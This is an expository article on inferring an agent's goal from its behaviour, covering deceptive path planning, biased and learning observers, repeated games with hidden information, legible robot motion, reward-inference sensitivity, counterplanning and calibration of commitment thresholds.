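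Masters and Sardina compared four ways of planning a deceptive path. The simplest goes to a false goal first and then to the true one. The other three go through a target point between the true goal and a false one, which is the closest point to the true goal where the path can still deceive an observer. One takes the shortest route through that point, another leans towards the false goal on the way, and the third avoids every cell where the true goal would seem the most likely.

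All four were tested on 50 problems from video-game maps, each with three extra candidate goals. The percentages are the share of the 50 paths that were deceptive at three stages along the part of the path before deception becomes impossible.

| Path | Average cost | 10% of the way | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, no deception intended | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 22% |
| False goal first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
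| Through the target point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 62% |
| Through the target point, leaning to the false goal | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 68% |
| Avoiding every revealing cell | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Avoiding every revealing cell made paths only 15% longer than the shortest ones, whereas going to the false goal first made them 74% longer. Another weakness of the false-goal strategy is that a person who sees the actor reach the false goal and walk on knows at once that it was false. The formula doesn't account for this and rates the wrong goal as more likely until the actor reaches the target point.

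The first row shows that ambiguity isn't evidence of deceit. Most of the ordinary shortest paths were deceptive by this criterion near the start, although nobody planned them to deceive.

### People as observers

These limits on deception apply to an observer that notices everything, remembers it and applies the formula correctly. In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) modelled an observer with three human weaknesses. In their examples, the observer continues to hold a false belief beyond these limits.

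The first weakness is confirmation bias. The modelled observer uses its posterior after each move as the prior for the next. It also sets β by how well the latest move fits the goal it already favours, ĝ:

```
β  =  exp( d(previous, ĝ) − d(current, ĝ) − d(previous, current) )
```

A move straight towards ĝ gives a β of 1, while a move one cell directly away gives 0.14. Moves that agree with the observer's belief therefore count for much more than moves that contradict it.

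Updating the prior causes trouble even if β doesn't change. The cost difference already covers the whole route, so multiplying it by the last posterior counts the early moves again at every step. Suppose the actor in the grid fakes C on its way to A, and β stays at 0.5. When the actor reaches A, an observer with fixed priors considers A and C equally likely, but one that updates its priors is 99.9% sure of C. Masters and colleagues offer this as a prediction of what people believe, whether or not they are right.

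In their example, an actor zigzags between two false goals before ending at the true one. The goal that a standard recogniser rates most likely changes at every turn, and it gives the true goal a final probability of 0.49. The biased observer ends with 0.04 for the true goal and 0.96 for the false goal that the actor approached first. Part of this gap comes from β, which stayed at 0.1 for the standard recogniser but reached 1 for the biased one.

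Selective attention is the second weakness. When several things happen at once, the modelled observer remembers only one. It chooses by multiplying how striking each event is by how relevant it seems. Relevance depends on how efficient the remembered behaviour would look with that event added. An actor can exploit this by staging a second sequence of events that looks more efficient than the real one. In the worked example, the actor takes a roundabout path to its goal while a staged sequence leads straight to a different one. The two are equally striking, but the observer remembers only the staged sequence and is 99% sure of the wrong goal after three steps. Each staged event it remembers also makes the next one seem more relevant.

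The third weakness is that the observer's memories fade until it drops them, usually oldest first. It then calculates costs from the first position it still remembers. Suppose the observer of the grid sees an actor go right three times and then up, but has forgotten everything before (3,0). From there, the move up fits B and C equally well. An observer that remembered the start would have almost ruled out B.

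Masters and colleagues support the model with worked examples and established psychology, but they did not test it on people. They cite an earlier experiment by Vered and colleagues, in which people ruled goals out too quickly, settled on one too soon and kept believing in it after the evidence had turned against it. Updated priors would explain this, although Vered and colleagues suggested that the participants were drawing on outside knowledge.

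### When the observer expects deception

In 2017, Masters and Sardina assumed a naive observer, one that does not expect deception. They considered this reasonable for a first or only encounter. The assumption is still common. For example, *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) describes a planner that finds deceptive routes for groups of agents against a passive observer that expects them to take optimal paths.

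Expecting deception helps a great deal against the fake in the grid. Suppose A and C are equally likely, and honest actors pick one of the shortest routes to their goal at random. Only one of the 924 shortest routes to C starts with a move up and six moves right. If one in 100 actors bound for A uses this route to fake C, an observer that knows this should conclude at (6,1) that

```
P(A | route)  =  0.01 / (0.01 + 1/924)  =  0.90
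```

The naive observer was 98% sure of C. The actor's route was too neat, because hardly any honest actor would have taken it.

Hiding a goal works better than faking one against an observer that suspects deception. If every actor bound for C walks along the bottom edge, its first six moves are the same as those of every honest actor bound for A. Even an observer that knows about the trick has only its prior for judging between A and C until the seventh move.

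Suspicion also makes the observer vulnerable to a double bluff. Once the observer treats the second-row route as a sign of A, an actor bound for C can take that route and the observer will wrongly conclude that it is heading for A. To interpret the route correctly, the observer has to know how often actors with each goal choose it.

Expecting deceit in general gives little protection against it, as stage magic shows. A companion article by Masters, Smith and Kirley, also called *Extended Goal Recognition* (2021), points out that magicians reliably deceive audiences who came expecting to be deceived. The audience knows that something it saw was false, but not what. The article also suggests that hiding something always involves showing something false. Somebody who hides coins in a jar, for instance, gives the impression that there is no money in the house.

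### An observer that learns

An observer that meets the same actor repeatedly can learn from experience how that actor deceives. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how long deception lasts against such an observer.

Their actors crossed grids of 49×49 or 100×100 cells with large obstacles and five candidate goals. The observer was a recurrent neural network that had first trained on shortest paths. Each run had 400 episodes, and in each episode:

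1. The observer saw the first 40–60% of the actor's trajectory and gave a probability for each goal.
2. The actor received those probabilities and could adjust its policy.
3. The observer received the full trajectory and the true goal, and adjusted its network with one training step.

Cao and colleagues repeated the runs 100 times with five kinds of actor, including an honest one. Two others planned ambiguous paths but did not learn from the encounters. One of these used the method from *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), which keeps several goals plausible. A reactive actor adjusted its policy after every episode to lower the probability the observer assigned to its true goal.

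The fifth actor used the new method, Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP). A reactive actor always prepares for the observer it has just met, but that observer has since learned more. DeMP makes the same adjustments after each episode, and every two episodes it also changes the starting policy for later adjustments. It chooses the starting policy based on how well the policy performs once it has been adjusted and the observer has learned.

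The 2021 method deceived the observer well at first, because the observer had seen few deceptive paths. But it kept using much the same path, which the observer learned to recognise. By the last episode, the observer identified every actor's true goal early on, except DeMP's. DeMP kept the probability of its true goal the lowest throughout by continually changing its routes. These were slightly longer than the other actors' routes.

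A second test added pirates that headed for whichever goal the observer rated most likely, to intercept the actor. Cao and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of three stages, using the actors and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 episodes. The pirates caught DeMP least often, but they caught all the actors, including DeMP, more often as the observer gained experience.

The set-up favours the actor, since few real adversaries would reveal their probabilities after each encounter. The observer's learning was also limited to one training step per episode. The paper describes the true goal both as chosen afresh for each episode and as part of a configuration picked at the start of a run. If the goal stayed the same throughout a run, the observer could have improved simply by learning what it was.

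No learner could infer an actor's goal from its early moves if those moves had the same probabilities whatever the goal. With five equally likely goals, the learner would have no basis for giving any of them a probability above 0.2. Masters and Sardina describe a 2005 experiment by Root and colleagues that works this way. Drones had to scout a route for ground troops while the enemy watched, so they flew over every road that could carry military traffic, and the enemy learned nothing about the route from watching them.

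### When an opponent should ignore what it knows

An actor that hides its goal completely can't take full advantage of knowing what it wants. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out when hiding it is still worthwhile. They studied zero-sum games that two players repeat many times, where only one player knows which of several possible games they are playing. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) sets out their results, including the two payoff structures used here.

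Suppose one of two shops, A or B, always keeps cash overnight. A thief knows which one, but a guard thinks each is equally likely. Every night the thief visits one shop and the guard watches one. If the thief visits the shop with the cash while the guard is at the other, the thief gains 1 and the guard loses 1. Each morning the guard learns where the thief went, but not whether it took anything.

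| | Cash in A: guard at B | Cash in A: guard at A | Cash in B: guard at B | Cash in B: guard at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief visits A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thief visits B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the thief goes straight to the cash, it earns 1/2 on average the first night. After that, the guard knows where the cash is and the thief earns nothing. If the thief instead picks a shop by coin toss every night, it avoids the guard half the time, and half of those visits are to the right shop. This guarantees an average of 1/4 a night throughout the game, and the guard learns nothing from the thief's visits.

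To show that the thief can't do better in the long run, let p be the guard's probability that the cash is in A. A thief that ignores what it knows is in effect playing the average of the two games:

```
                guard at B     guard at A
visit A             p              0
visit B             0            1 − p
```

If it visits A with probability x, it earns px when the guard is at B and (1 − p)(1 − x) when the guard is at A. Its best choice makes these equal, which gives x = 1 − p and a payoff of

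```
u(p)  =  p(1 − p)
```

This is the non-revealing value, the most the thief can secure without giving anything away. At p = 1/2 it is 1/4.

The thief could also reveal part of what it knows. For example, it could choose its first visit so that the guard's belief moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, with equal probability, and then reveal nothing more. It would be worse off, because u(3/4) and u(1/4) are both 3/16. In general, an informed player can move the other's belief from p to any set of beliefs whose average is p, and then earn the average of u over those beliefs. The highest average it can achieve is the value at p of the concave hull of u, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below u.

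Aumann and Maschler proved that this is exactly what the informed player can secure per round in a long game. The thief can't get more because the guard's belief must stay between 0 and 1, and on average the belief after the next round equals the current one, so it eventually settles. From then on the thief almost ignores what it knows, and earns at most about u at that belief. The curve p(1 − p) is already concave, so it is its own hull, and the thief does best by revealing nothing.

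Replacing each 1 with −1 reverses the conclusion. Suppose a smuggler's goods are illegal on only one of two roads, and the smuggler knows which. It loses 1 if it takes that road while an inspector is there, and nothing otherwise. If it ignored what it knew, the most it could secure would be

```
u(p)  =  −p(1 − p)
```

At p = 1/2 this is a loss of 1/4 per trip. The curve dips in the middle and rises to 0 at both ends, so its concave hull is the line at 0. The smuggler gets 0 by taking the safe road every time. The inspector soon learns which road the goods are illegal on, but the smuggler never uses that road.

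In some games, the informed player does best by revealing only part of what it knows. In another of Renault's examples, it secures only 0 per round in the long run if it reveals everything or reveals nothing. Its best strategy is to pick one of two actions at the start and repeat it in every round. It picks the action that suggests the truth with probability 3/4 and the misleading one with probability 1/4, and secures 1 per round. After one round, an observer that knows this strategy is 75% sure of whatever the action suggests, and watching for longer doesn't make it any surer.

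Watching can be worthwhile even when the observer learns nothing. If the guard never heard where the thief had been, the thief could go to the cash every night and earn 1/2 on average. The thief earns only half that when it has to avoid being recognised.

However, inferring the goal from the visits would be a mistake. Suppose the guard assumes that the thief visits the right shop nine nights out of ten, when it actually chooses by tossing a coin. After ten nights, there is about a 75% chance that one shop has had at least two more visits than the other. The guard would then be at least 98% sure that the cash was in that shop, but would be wrong half the time.

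The theorem applies to long zero-sum games in which the hidden fact never changes and the informed player is patient. Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extended part of it to long-run payoffs that are not averages. The informed player can still secure at least the height of the concave hull, but the other player may be unable to prevent the informed player from getting more.

### When an adversary's behaviour is informative

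Real adversaries often fall short of these conditions, and their behaviour can then reveal their goals. An observer has reason to learn from an adversary's behaviour in the following cases:

- **The adversary doesn't know about the observer, or doesn't care.** A thief that hasn't noticed the camera has no reason to toss a coin.
- **It can't reach its goal without giving it away.** An actor bound for C has to leave the bottom edge eventually. The evidence is then good, but it may come too late to be of use.
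- **Hiding costs more than discovery.** A thief that plans only one raid should go straight to the cash, and so should one on its last night.
- **The observer can't use the information.** The smuggler's behaviour is completely revealing for this reason.
- **It hides badly.** The 2021 planner in Cao and colleagues' experiment gave itself away by repeating the same kind of path.

If none of these applies, a capable adversary's behaviour is weak evidence of its goal. Masters and Sardina cite the game theorist João Hespanha's advice that an observer which no longer knows what to believe should decide as if it had observed nothing.

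The smuggler case also shows that the value of information to the observer affects how much of it the observer gets. In a zero-sum game, the informed player reveals its goal only when doing so leaves it no worse off overall, so a skilled opponent protects the facts that would help the observer most.

### Actors that want to be understood

Partners have the opposite incentive, because they gain when the observer infers their goal early. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished between predictable and legible movements by a helpful robot. A movement is predictable if it is what an observer who knew the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly.

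Predictability and legibility can conflict, as their experiments confirmed. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together. The predictable movement is a nearly straight line, which for most of its length could lead to either cup. The legible movement swings out to the right, which takes longer but rules out the left-hand cup early. Equally efficient routes can also differ in legibility. For example, the helpful actor in the first section turns upward after one move on its way to C instead of following the bottom edge.

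A robot that exaggerates its movements to show its goal can go too far. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a movement could depart from what people expect, and tested the results on people new to the robot. Exaggeration made the robot's goal clearer within the limit, but beyond it people found the movement confusing and became less confident about what the robot intended.

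A legible movement, which is exaggerated to make the goal clear, is good evidence only if the actor wants the observer to infer the goal correctly. A partner may swing to the right to show that it is reaching for the right-hand cup, but a rival could make the same movement to fake that goal before taking the left-hand cup.

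## How a wrong goal damages prediction and response

A wrongly inferred goal does harm only once the observer acts on it. Normally the observer uses the goal to predict the actor's moves, then chooses a response based on that prediction. The actor's reaction becomes evidence for the observer's next inference. The error can shrink or grow at each step.

### From the goal to the prediction

Inferring the wrong goal damages long-range predictions more than short-range ones. Suppose an actor in the grid is at (3,1) on its way to A, but the observer believes it is going to C. If actors pick one of the shortest routes at random, an actor bound for A moves right next with probability 3/4, and one bound for C does so with probability 3/8. The table shows the overlap between the predictions for the two goals, which is how much probability they both assign to the same cells.

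| Moves ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the predictions for A and C | 38% | 11% | 2% | 0% |

A wrong goal does the most damage to predictions several steps ahead, and agents infer goals largely to make such predictions. An observer that only needs to avoid a collision on the next move may never notice its mistake, but one that plans to meet the actor at its destination will end up six cells away.

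### Acting on the likeliest goal or on the whole posterior

Suppose the observer wants to block the actor. It scores 1 if it blocks the true goal and 0 if it blocks a wrong one. It can also take a middle position, which scores 0.8 whatever the goal is.

When the actor reaches (3,1), an observer with β = 0.5 gives C a probability of 0.71. It expects to earn 0.71 by blocking C and more by taking the middle position, so it takes the middle position. An observer with β = 2 gives C a probability of 0.98 and commits to blocking it. If 70% of the actors that behave this way go to C, committing earns 0.70 a round on average, so the second observer earns 0.10 less than it would from the middle position because it is overconfident.

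Both observers consider C the likeliest goal. If they acted only on that, ignoring its probability, both would commit:

| What the observer acts on | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest goal only | blocks C, earns 0.70 | blocks C, earns 0.70 |
| The whole posterior | takes the middle, earns 0.80 | blocks C, earns 0.70 |

Using the whole posterior helps only if its probabilities are accurate enough to lead to the right choice. In this example, the observer commits once C's probability passes 0.8, which happens when β is about 0.72. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore causes no loss, but raising it to 0.75 causes the full loss of 0.10 a round. Any further increase makes the observer more overconfident without adding to the loss.

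Too little confidence can also reduce the observer's payoff. If 98% of these actors went to C, a cautious observer would still earn 0.80, but it could earn 0.98 by blocking C. However, taking the middle position is never more than 0.2 worse than blocking the right goal, whereas blocking a wrong goal is 0.8 worse than taking the middle. With other payoffs, the observer should commit at a different probability.

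Inferring the wrong goal does no harm if the right response is the same for the inferred goal and the actual one, as when A and C are behind a single door that the observer can guard.

A wrong inference does more damage when the observer can't undo its response. A wrong block earns 0 in this example because the observer has no time to reach the true goal. If it could turn back and still earn 0.5, committing to C would earn 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85 on average. That is more than the middle position earns, so the observer would do better to commit, even though its inference is just as likely to be wrong.

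### When the response changes the evidence

The observer's response can also corrupt what it learns next. Suppose 70% of actors want C and 30% want A, and any actor whose goal is blocked goes to the other goal. The observer records where each actor ends up and blocks whichever goal appears most often in its recent records.

If the observer blocks C, every actor ends up at A, including the 70% that wanted C. The observer infers from the records that all actors want A and moves its block there, so every actor then ends up at C. The records always show actors reaching the unblocked goal, so each switch looks like a change in what actors want. An observer that spends half its time at each goal earns 0.50 a round, less than the 0.70 it would have earned by staying at C and learning nothing.

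The observer can avoid this error by including its own response in the likelihood:

```
P(action | state, goal, observer's response)
```

Turning away from C after seeing it blocked is evidence that the actor wanted C. The observer could also rely only on moves the actor made before it could see the block.

Some responses prevent the observer from discovering its mistake. If police arrest a suspect at the entrance to a station, they never find out which train the suspect would have boarded. Other responses produce the behaviour that the observer wrongly expected, as when each of the two hunters in an earlier section kept choosing hares because the other did.

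Few experiments follow an error through all these steps. Petran and Edelkamp blanked the goal input of their trained foragers, which tests the effect of a missing goal rather than a wrong one.

### How far a wrong model of the actor can distort the inference

In the blocking example, the wrong β changed the observer's confidence but not its ranking of the goals. Other errors can make the observer infer the opposite of what the actor wants. Most of the theory on such errors comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer infers a reward function from behaviour instead of choosing from a list of goals.

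Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether an almost correct model of a person guarantees an almost correct reward function. Their observer describes the reward function by a set of numbers, θ, and chooses the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. Researchers often prefer this point estimate because computing a posterior over reward functions is difficult in complex environments.

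They found that there is no such guarantee in general. For any assumed model with continuous actions and any set of observations, they can construct an actor that differs from the model as little as they like, yet misleads the observer badly. The squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. Their simplest example works like this:

1. The actor picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ), which is highest when a equals θ.
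2. The observer assumes that the actor is more likely to pick numbers with higher rewards.
3. The actor's θ is close to 0, so it should favour low numbers. But it also hugely overvalues a tiny interval next to 1.
4. The observer sees it pick a number in that interval and infers that θ is close to 1.

The actor is more likely to pick any given number in the interval than any given number outside it, but the interval is so narrow that the actor rarely picks a number from it. The observer's model is therefore almost exactly right overall and is wrong only for the action the observer happened to see. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the actor's bias has to coincide with the observed actions.

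They then identified a condition that rules out such cases and limits the error:

```
average ‖inferred θ − true θ‖²  ≤  (2/c) · average KL(actual behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The average on the right covers the states the actor visits. The constant c describes how sharply the likelihood peaks around one value of θ. The formula also assumes that the behaviour would identify a single θ if the model were correct.

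The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly requires that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further doesn't make the action attractive again. Many choices meet this condition. For example, somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. But Hong and colleagues found a simple exception, a 3×3 grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, though not in between.

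The bound is weaker than it looks because it limits the squared error. With c = 1, a divergence of 0.01 allows a typical error of about 0.14, and halving that error requires reducing the divergence to 0.0025. Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence for an actor with mistaken beliefs about what its actions do. With the five actions, rewards and discounting of their gridworlds, that bound is at least 75,000 times the size of the mistake. This second bound guarantees that the error shrinks to zero as the mistake does, but it hardly limits the error from a moderate mistake.

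The experiments were more encouraging, because small differences between the actor and the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward in every test. In three gridworlds, an actor could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go past lava to a goal worth 3. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The observer had to infer the value of the goal. Some actors underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal too readily, while others cared too little about later rewards and preferred the waypoint. In the video game Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer the position of a landing pad by watching pilots that misjudged their thrusters or were still learning.

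Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then mixed increasing amounts of that policy into the observer's model. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model became more like the players.

These tests are easier than the general problem. Each has only one unknown number, and the test with human data improves the observer's model by adding the behaviour the observer is trying to interpret, so every change is in the right direction. A researcher who adds a plausible but wrong bias could make the model worse. Even a small error in the reward can lead to a bad response because, as Hong and colleagues point out, some new environments greatly magnify small disagreements about reward.

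Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error as a distance between numbers. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not which policies are better. Conversely, a reward function that is close to zero everywhere is numerically close to its exact opposite. Skalse and Abate instead measure how differently the inferred and true reward functions rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found that:

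- Under all the usual models that vary smoothly with the reward, a tiny change in the observed behaviour can lead to a completely different reward function. For example, an actor that barely wants to reach C and one that barely wants to avoid it both move almost at random.
- If the observer is even slightly wrong about how the actor discounts future rewards, or about what its actions do, nothing guarantees an error below 0.5, which is very large on this scale.
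- If the observer is wrong only about β, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly.

The last result is consistent with the blocking example, in which the observer lost 0.10 a round by using a wrong β. Skalse and Abate's observer knows the actor's whole policy and can compensate for a wrong β by scaling every reward up or down. The observer in the grid has seen only four moves and has fixed the penalty for each move at 1, so a wrong β makes it too confident or not confident enough.

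Skalse and Abate's negative results are also compatible with the experiments by Hong and colleagues, because the results concern what an observer can't guarantee, while the experiments tested a few particular biases. Skalse and Abate suggest that considering fewer reward functions might remove some of the bad cases. An observer can do this by using a short list of candidate goals, provided the true goal is on the list.

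Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared observers that knew how an actor was irrational with observers that always assumed it was noisily rational. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the inferred reward far more than the type of irrationality did when the observer knew about it. In one gridworld, a short-sighted actor goes to the bottom reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see the one at the top. An observer that assumes the actor saw both concludes that the bottom reward must be worth nearly as much as the top one. A helper acting on that conclusion might settle for the bottom reward on the actor's behalf.

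### Blocking an opponent before its goal is clear

Counterplanning puts the blocking problem into practice. The observer infers an opponent's goal and then plans how to make it unreachable. Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks*, automated this in four steps:

1. The observer uses Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method to find the most probable goal, or goals if several are tied.
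2. It finds the landmarks that all of those goals share.
3. It discards any landmark that the opponent can reach before the observer can remove it. From the rest, it chooses the one the opponent would reach first.
4. It plans how to remove that landmark.

For example, police see a fugitive at the first of three junctions on the only road to the airport. They can set up one checkpoint. It is too late to use the first junction, so they choose the second.

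Each row of the table below covers ten problems. In each cell, the first number is how many times the observer identified the true goal, and the second is how many times it blocked the opponent. The columns show how much of its plan the opponent had carried out before the observer responded. These results are for a planner that calculates exact costs.

| Domain | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
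| Delivering parcels | 6 / 7 | 6 / 7 | 7 / 8 | 9 / 6 |
| Stacking blocks | 2 / 4 | 3 / 6 | 5 / 8 | 8 / 7 |
| Escaping from a city, 4 destinations | 5 / 6 | 6 / 8 | 6 / 8 | 9 / 9 |
| Escaping from a city, 10 destinations | 3 / 5 | 5 / 6 | 6 / 4 | 6 / 4 |
| Grid with locked doors | 3 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 0 |
| Network intrusion | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |

In half of the 24 conditions, the observer stopped the opponent more often than it identified the goal. Pozanco and colleagues explain that the observer sometimes chose the wrong goal but removed a landmark that the true goal also needed. In the blocks task, for instance, the opponent wanted to put one block on top of another but couldn't pick up a block that the observer had painted, so painting one block could rule out several possible goals.

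In the parcel problems, waiting for 70% of the plan instead of 50% raised correct goals from seven to nine but reduced successful blocks from eight to six. By then, the opponent had already passed many of the landmarks. The observer did worst in the grid with locked doors, where its own plans averaged 4.5 actions, compared with one in the other domains. Each count is out of only ten problems, so a difference of one means little.

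The observer always stopped the network intruder, but delay let the intruder complete more of its plan first. The intruder had completed about 40% of the plan if the observer responded at the earliest point, and about 90% if the observer responded at the latest.

In *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks*, the observer stands still until it has a goal to block. In *Anticipatory Counterplanning*, it starts moving straight away, heading for a centroid until it finds a landmark whose removal would block every goal it still considers likely. A centroid is a state with the lowest average cost of reaching the landmarks the observer might have to remove, where landmarks that belong to several goals count for more. Moving towards it hedges between the likely goals, as the middle position does in the grid.

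The experiment compared this observer with one that waits, one that heads for a randomly chosen candidate and one that moves at random. The table shows how often each stopped the opponent in 100 problems per domain.

| Domain | Waits | Heads for the centroid | Heads for a random candidate | Moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police and fugitive | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Painting blocks | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
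| Mars rover and Martian | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Companies hiring graduates | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Hedging worked at least as well as guessing in every domain, although differences of 0.1 could be due to chance. Guessing did better than waiting. An early guess does little harm in these problems because the observer can change direction as soon as it has more evidence.

The centroid can still be the wrong place to go. In one example, a police patrol moves towards three cells in the middle of the map because two of the fugitive's three escape routes pass through them. If the fugitive is taking the third route, to the airport, the patrol should have gone the other way. The centroid gives the best chance on average, but it favours goals that share landmarks over a goal that shares none.

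Both studies assume that the opponent keeps to its plan and can't restore a landmark once the observer has removed it. Their success rates therefore reflect errors in recognition and response, but not the opponent's reaction. A fugitive who sees a checkpoint and takes another road would be harder to stop, and would also change the evidence used to infer their goal.

### Errors in models of models

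When agents model each other, an observer may need to be right about the actor's goal, what the actor thinks the observer wants, and how the actor expects the observer to respond. If the observer is right about each 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it is right about all three only 73% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, and some do much more harm than others.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this for a robot that learns a person's objective by watching. A literal person does what is best for the objective, while a pedagogic person chooses behaviour that will teach the robot the objective. The robot is called literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

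Suppose a robot has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed, and it sees a person use the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. With equal priors, a literal robot therefore gives a 1/3 probability that the grass is allowed, while a pedagogic robot rules out that possibility.

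If the person is in fact pedagogic, the literal robot's conclusion is too weak but points in the right direction. If the person is literal and just happened to use the pavement, the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false. Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every game where the person and the robot have the same payoffs:

```
pedagogic person + pedagogic robot
  ≥  pedagogic person + literal robot
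  ≥  literal person + literal robot
  ≥  literal person + pedagogic robot
```

The first and last inequalities hold because a robot does best when its assumption about the person is correct. The middle one holds because the pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot and does at least as well as a literal person would. The same argument applies at deeper levels, where the person allows for a robot that allows for teaching, and so on. With a partner, assuming one level too many is therefore never better than assuming one too few.

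The proof was tested on data from 60 people who had moved through grids with tiles of three colours, each colour either safe or carrying a penalty. Some people were literal, meaning they earned points only for their own moves. Others were pedagogic, meaning they knew that somebody would learn from watching them. As the proof predicts, a robot that mistook literal people for pedagogic ones inferred the right objective less often than a robot that made the opposite mistake.

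The literal robot also did slightly better when people were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic robot had done better with simulated teachers, so the people must have differed from the model. Only 70% of those asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. Simulating that mixture reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

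Milli and Dragan showed that using a model that predicts behaviour better can make the inferred goal less accurate. In their example, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but it gives the true objectives a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 under the less predictive model. (The paper misprints an exponent in this calculation, but its claim is correct.) This can happen when a model is better at predicting actions that already reveal the objective but worse at predicting ambiguous ones.

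The ranking doesn't carry over to rivals, because a rival that adapts to the observer leaves the observer worse off. Suppose a thief and a guard each choose between two shops, A and B. The simplest thief goes to A, so the guard watches A. A thief who expects this goes to B, and a guard who expects that watches B. Each extra level of reasoning reverses that player's choice. A guard who misjudges the thief by one level is therefore always at the wrong shop, but one who misjudges the thief by two levels is always at the right one. A guard who chooses by tossing a coin is at the right shop half the time, however many levels ahead the thief thinks.

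## Deciding when to act on an inferred goal

An inferred goal can be reliable enough for one decision but not for another. Suppose an observer is 75% sure that its partner wants the screwdriver. That is enough to justify fetching it, because a mistake wastes only a short walk, but not enough to justify throwing the other tools away.

### The commitment threshold

Let r be what the observer earns if it commits to the actor's true goal, w what it earns if it commits to a wrong one, and h what it earns if it hedges. If the goal has probability p, committing earns pr + (1 − p)w on average. The observer should commit when this is more than h, which means

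```
p  >  (h − w) / (r − w)
```

In the blocking example from the previous section, r is 1, w is 0 and h is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.8. The next table adds three other decisions, with invented payoffs for the last two.

| Decision | r | w | h | Commit if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a goal, with no time to turn back | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Block a goal, with time to turn back | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
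| Fetch a tool that a partner may need | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Accuse a customer of stealing | 1 | −20 | 0 | 0.95 |

A posterior of 0.71 justifies the second and third actions but not the first and fourth.

The formula assumes that hedging pays the same whatever the goal is. A patrol that waits between two of three exits is better placed for those two than for the third. If hedging earns h₁ when the likeliest goal is the true one and h₀ when it isn't, the rule becomes

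```
p  >  (h₀ − w) / [ (h₀ − w) + (r − h₁) ]
```

With h₁ = 0.9 and h₀ = 0.6, the threshold for a block with no time to turn back rises to 0.86, because committing gains little over a hedge that already covers the most likely goal.

### Measuring calibration

The rule works only if p is accurate, so the recogniser has to be calibrated. Of the goals it gives an 80% probability, about 80% must turn out to be correct. Accuracy and F1 scores, which researchers often use to compare recognisers, don't measure how confident the recogniser was. Before applying the rule to GRAIL or GRAML, a designer would have to convert their scores into probabilities, using trajectories with known goals.

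A designer can measure calibration in three steps:

1. Collect trajectories from actors whose goals are known, leaving out any that helped to train the recogniser or set β.
2. Cut each trajectory at the point where the observer would have to decide, and run the recogniser on what remains.
3. Group the cases by the probability of the top goal, and compare the average probability in each group with the share of cases in which that goal was the true one.

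Suppose 200 trajectories give these results:

| Probability of the top goal | Cases | Average probability | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| above 0.9 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is about 0.11. For an observer with a threshold of 0.8, the last row matters more. The observer would commit in all 50 of those cases but be right in only 76% of them, so it would do better to hedge.

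With 50 cases, that 76% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could be above the threshold. The designer would need more than 400 such cases to tell 76% from 80% with any confidence. Recognisers are rarely tested on that many of their highest-confidence cases.

If a recogniser is overconfident, the designer can lower β until its probabilities match how often the inferred goals turn out to be correct. That correction holds only for similar actors with similar priors. A recogniser calibrated on honest actors will be overconfident about actors that fake their goals, and its probabilities will also be wrong if a new road makes one destination more popular.

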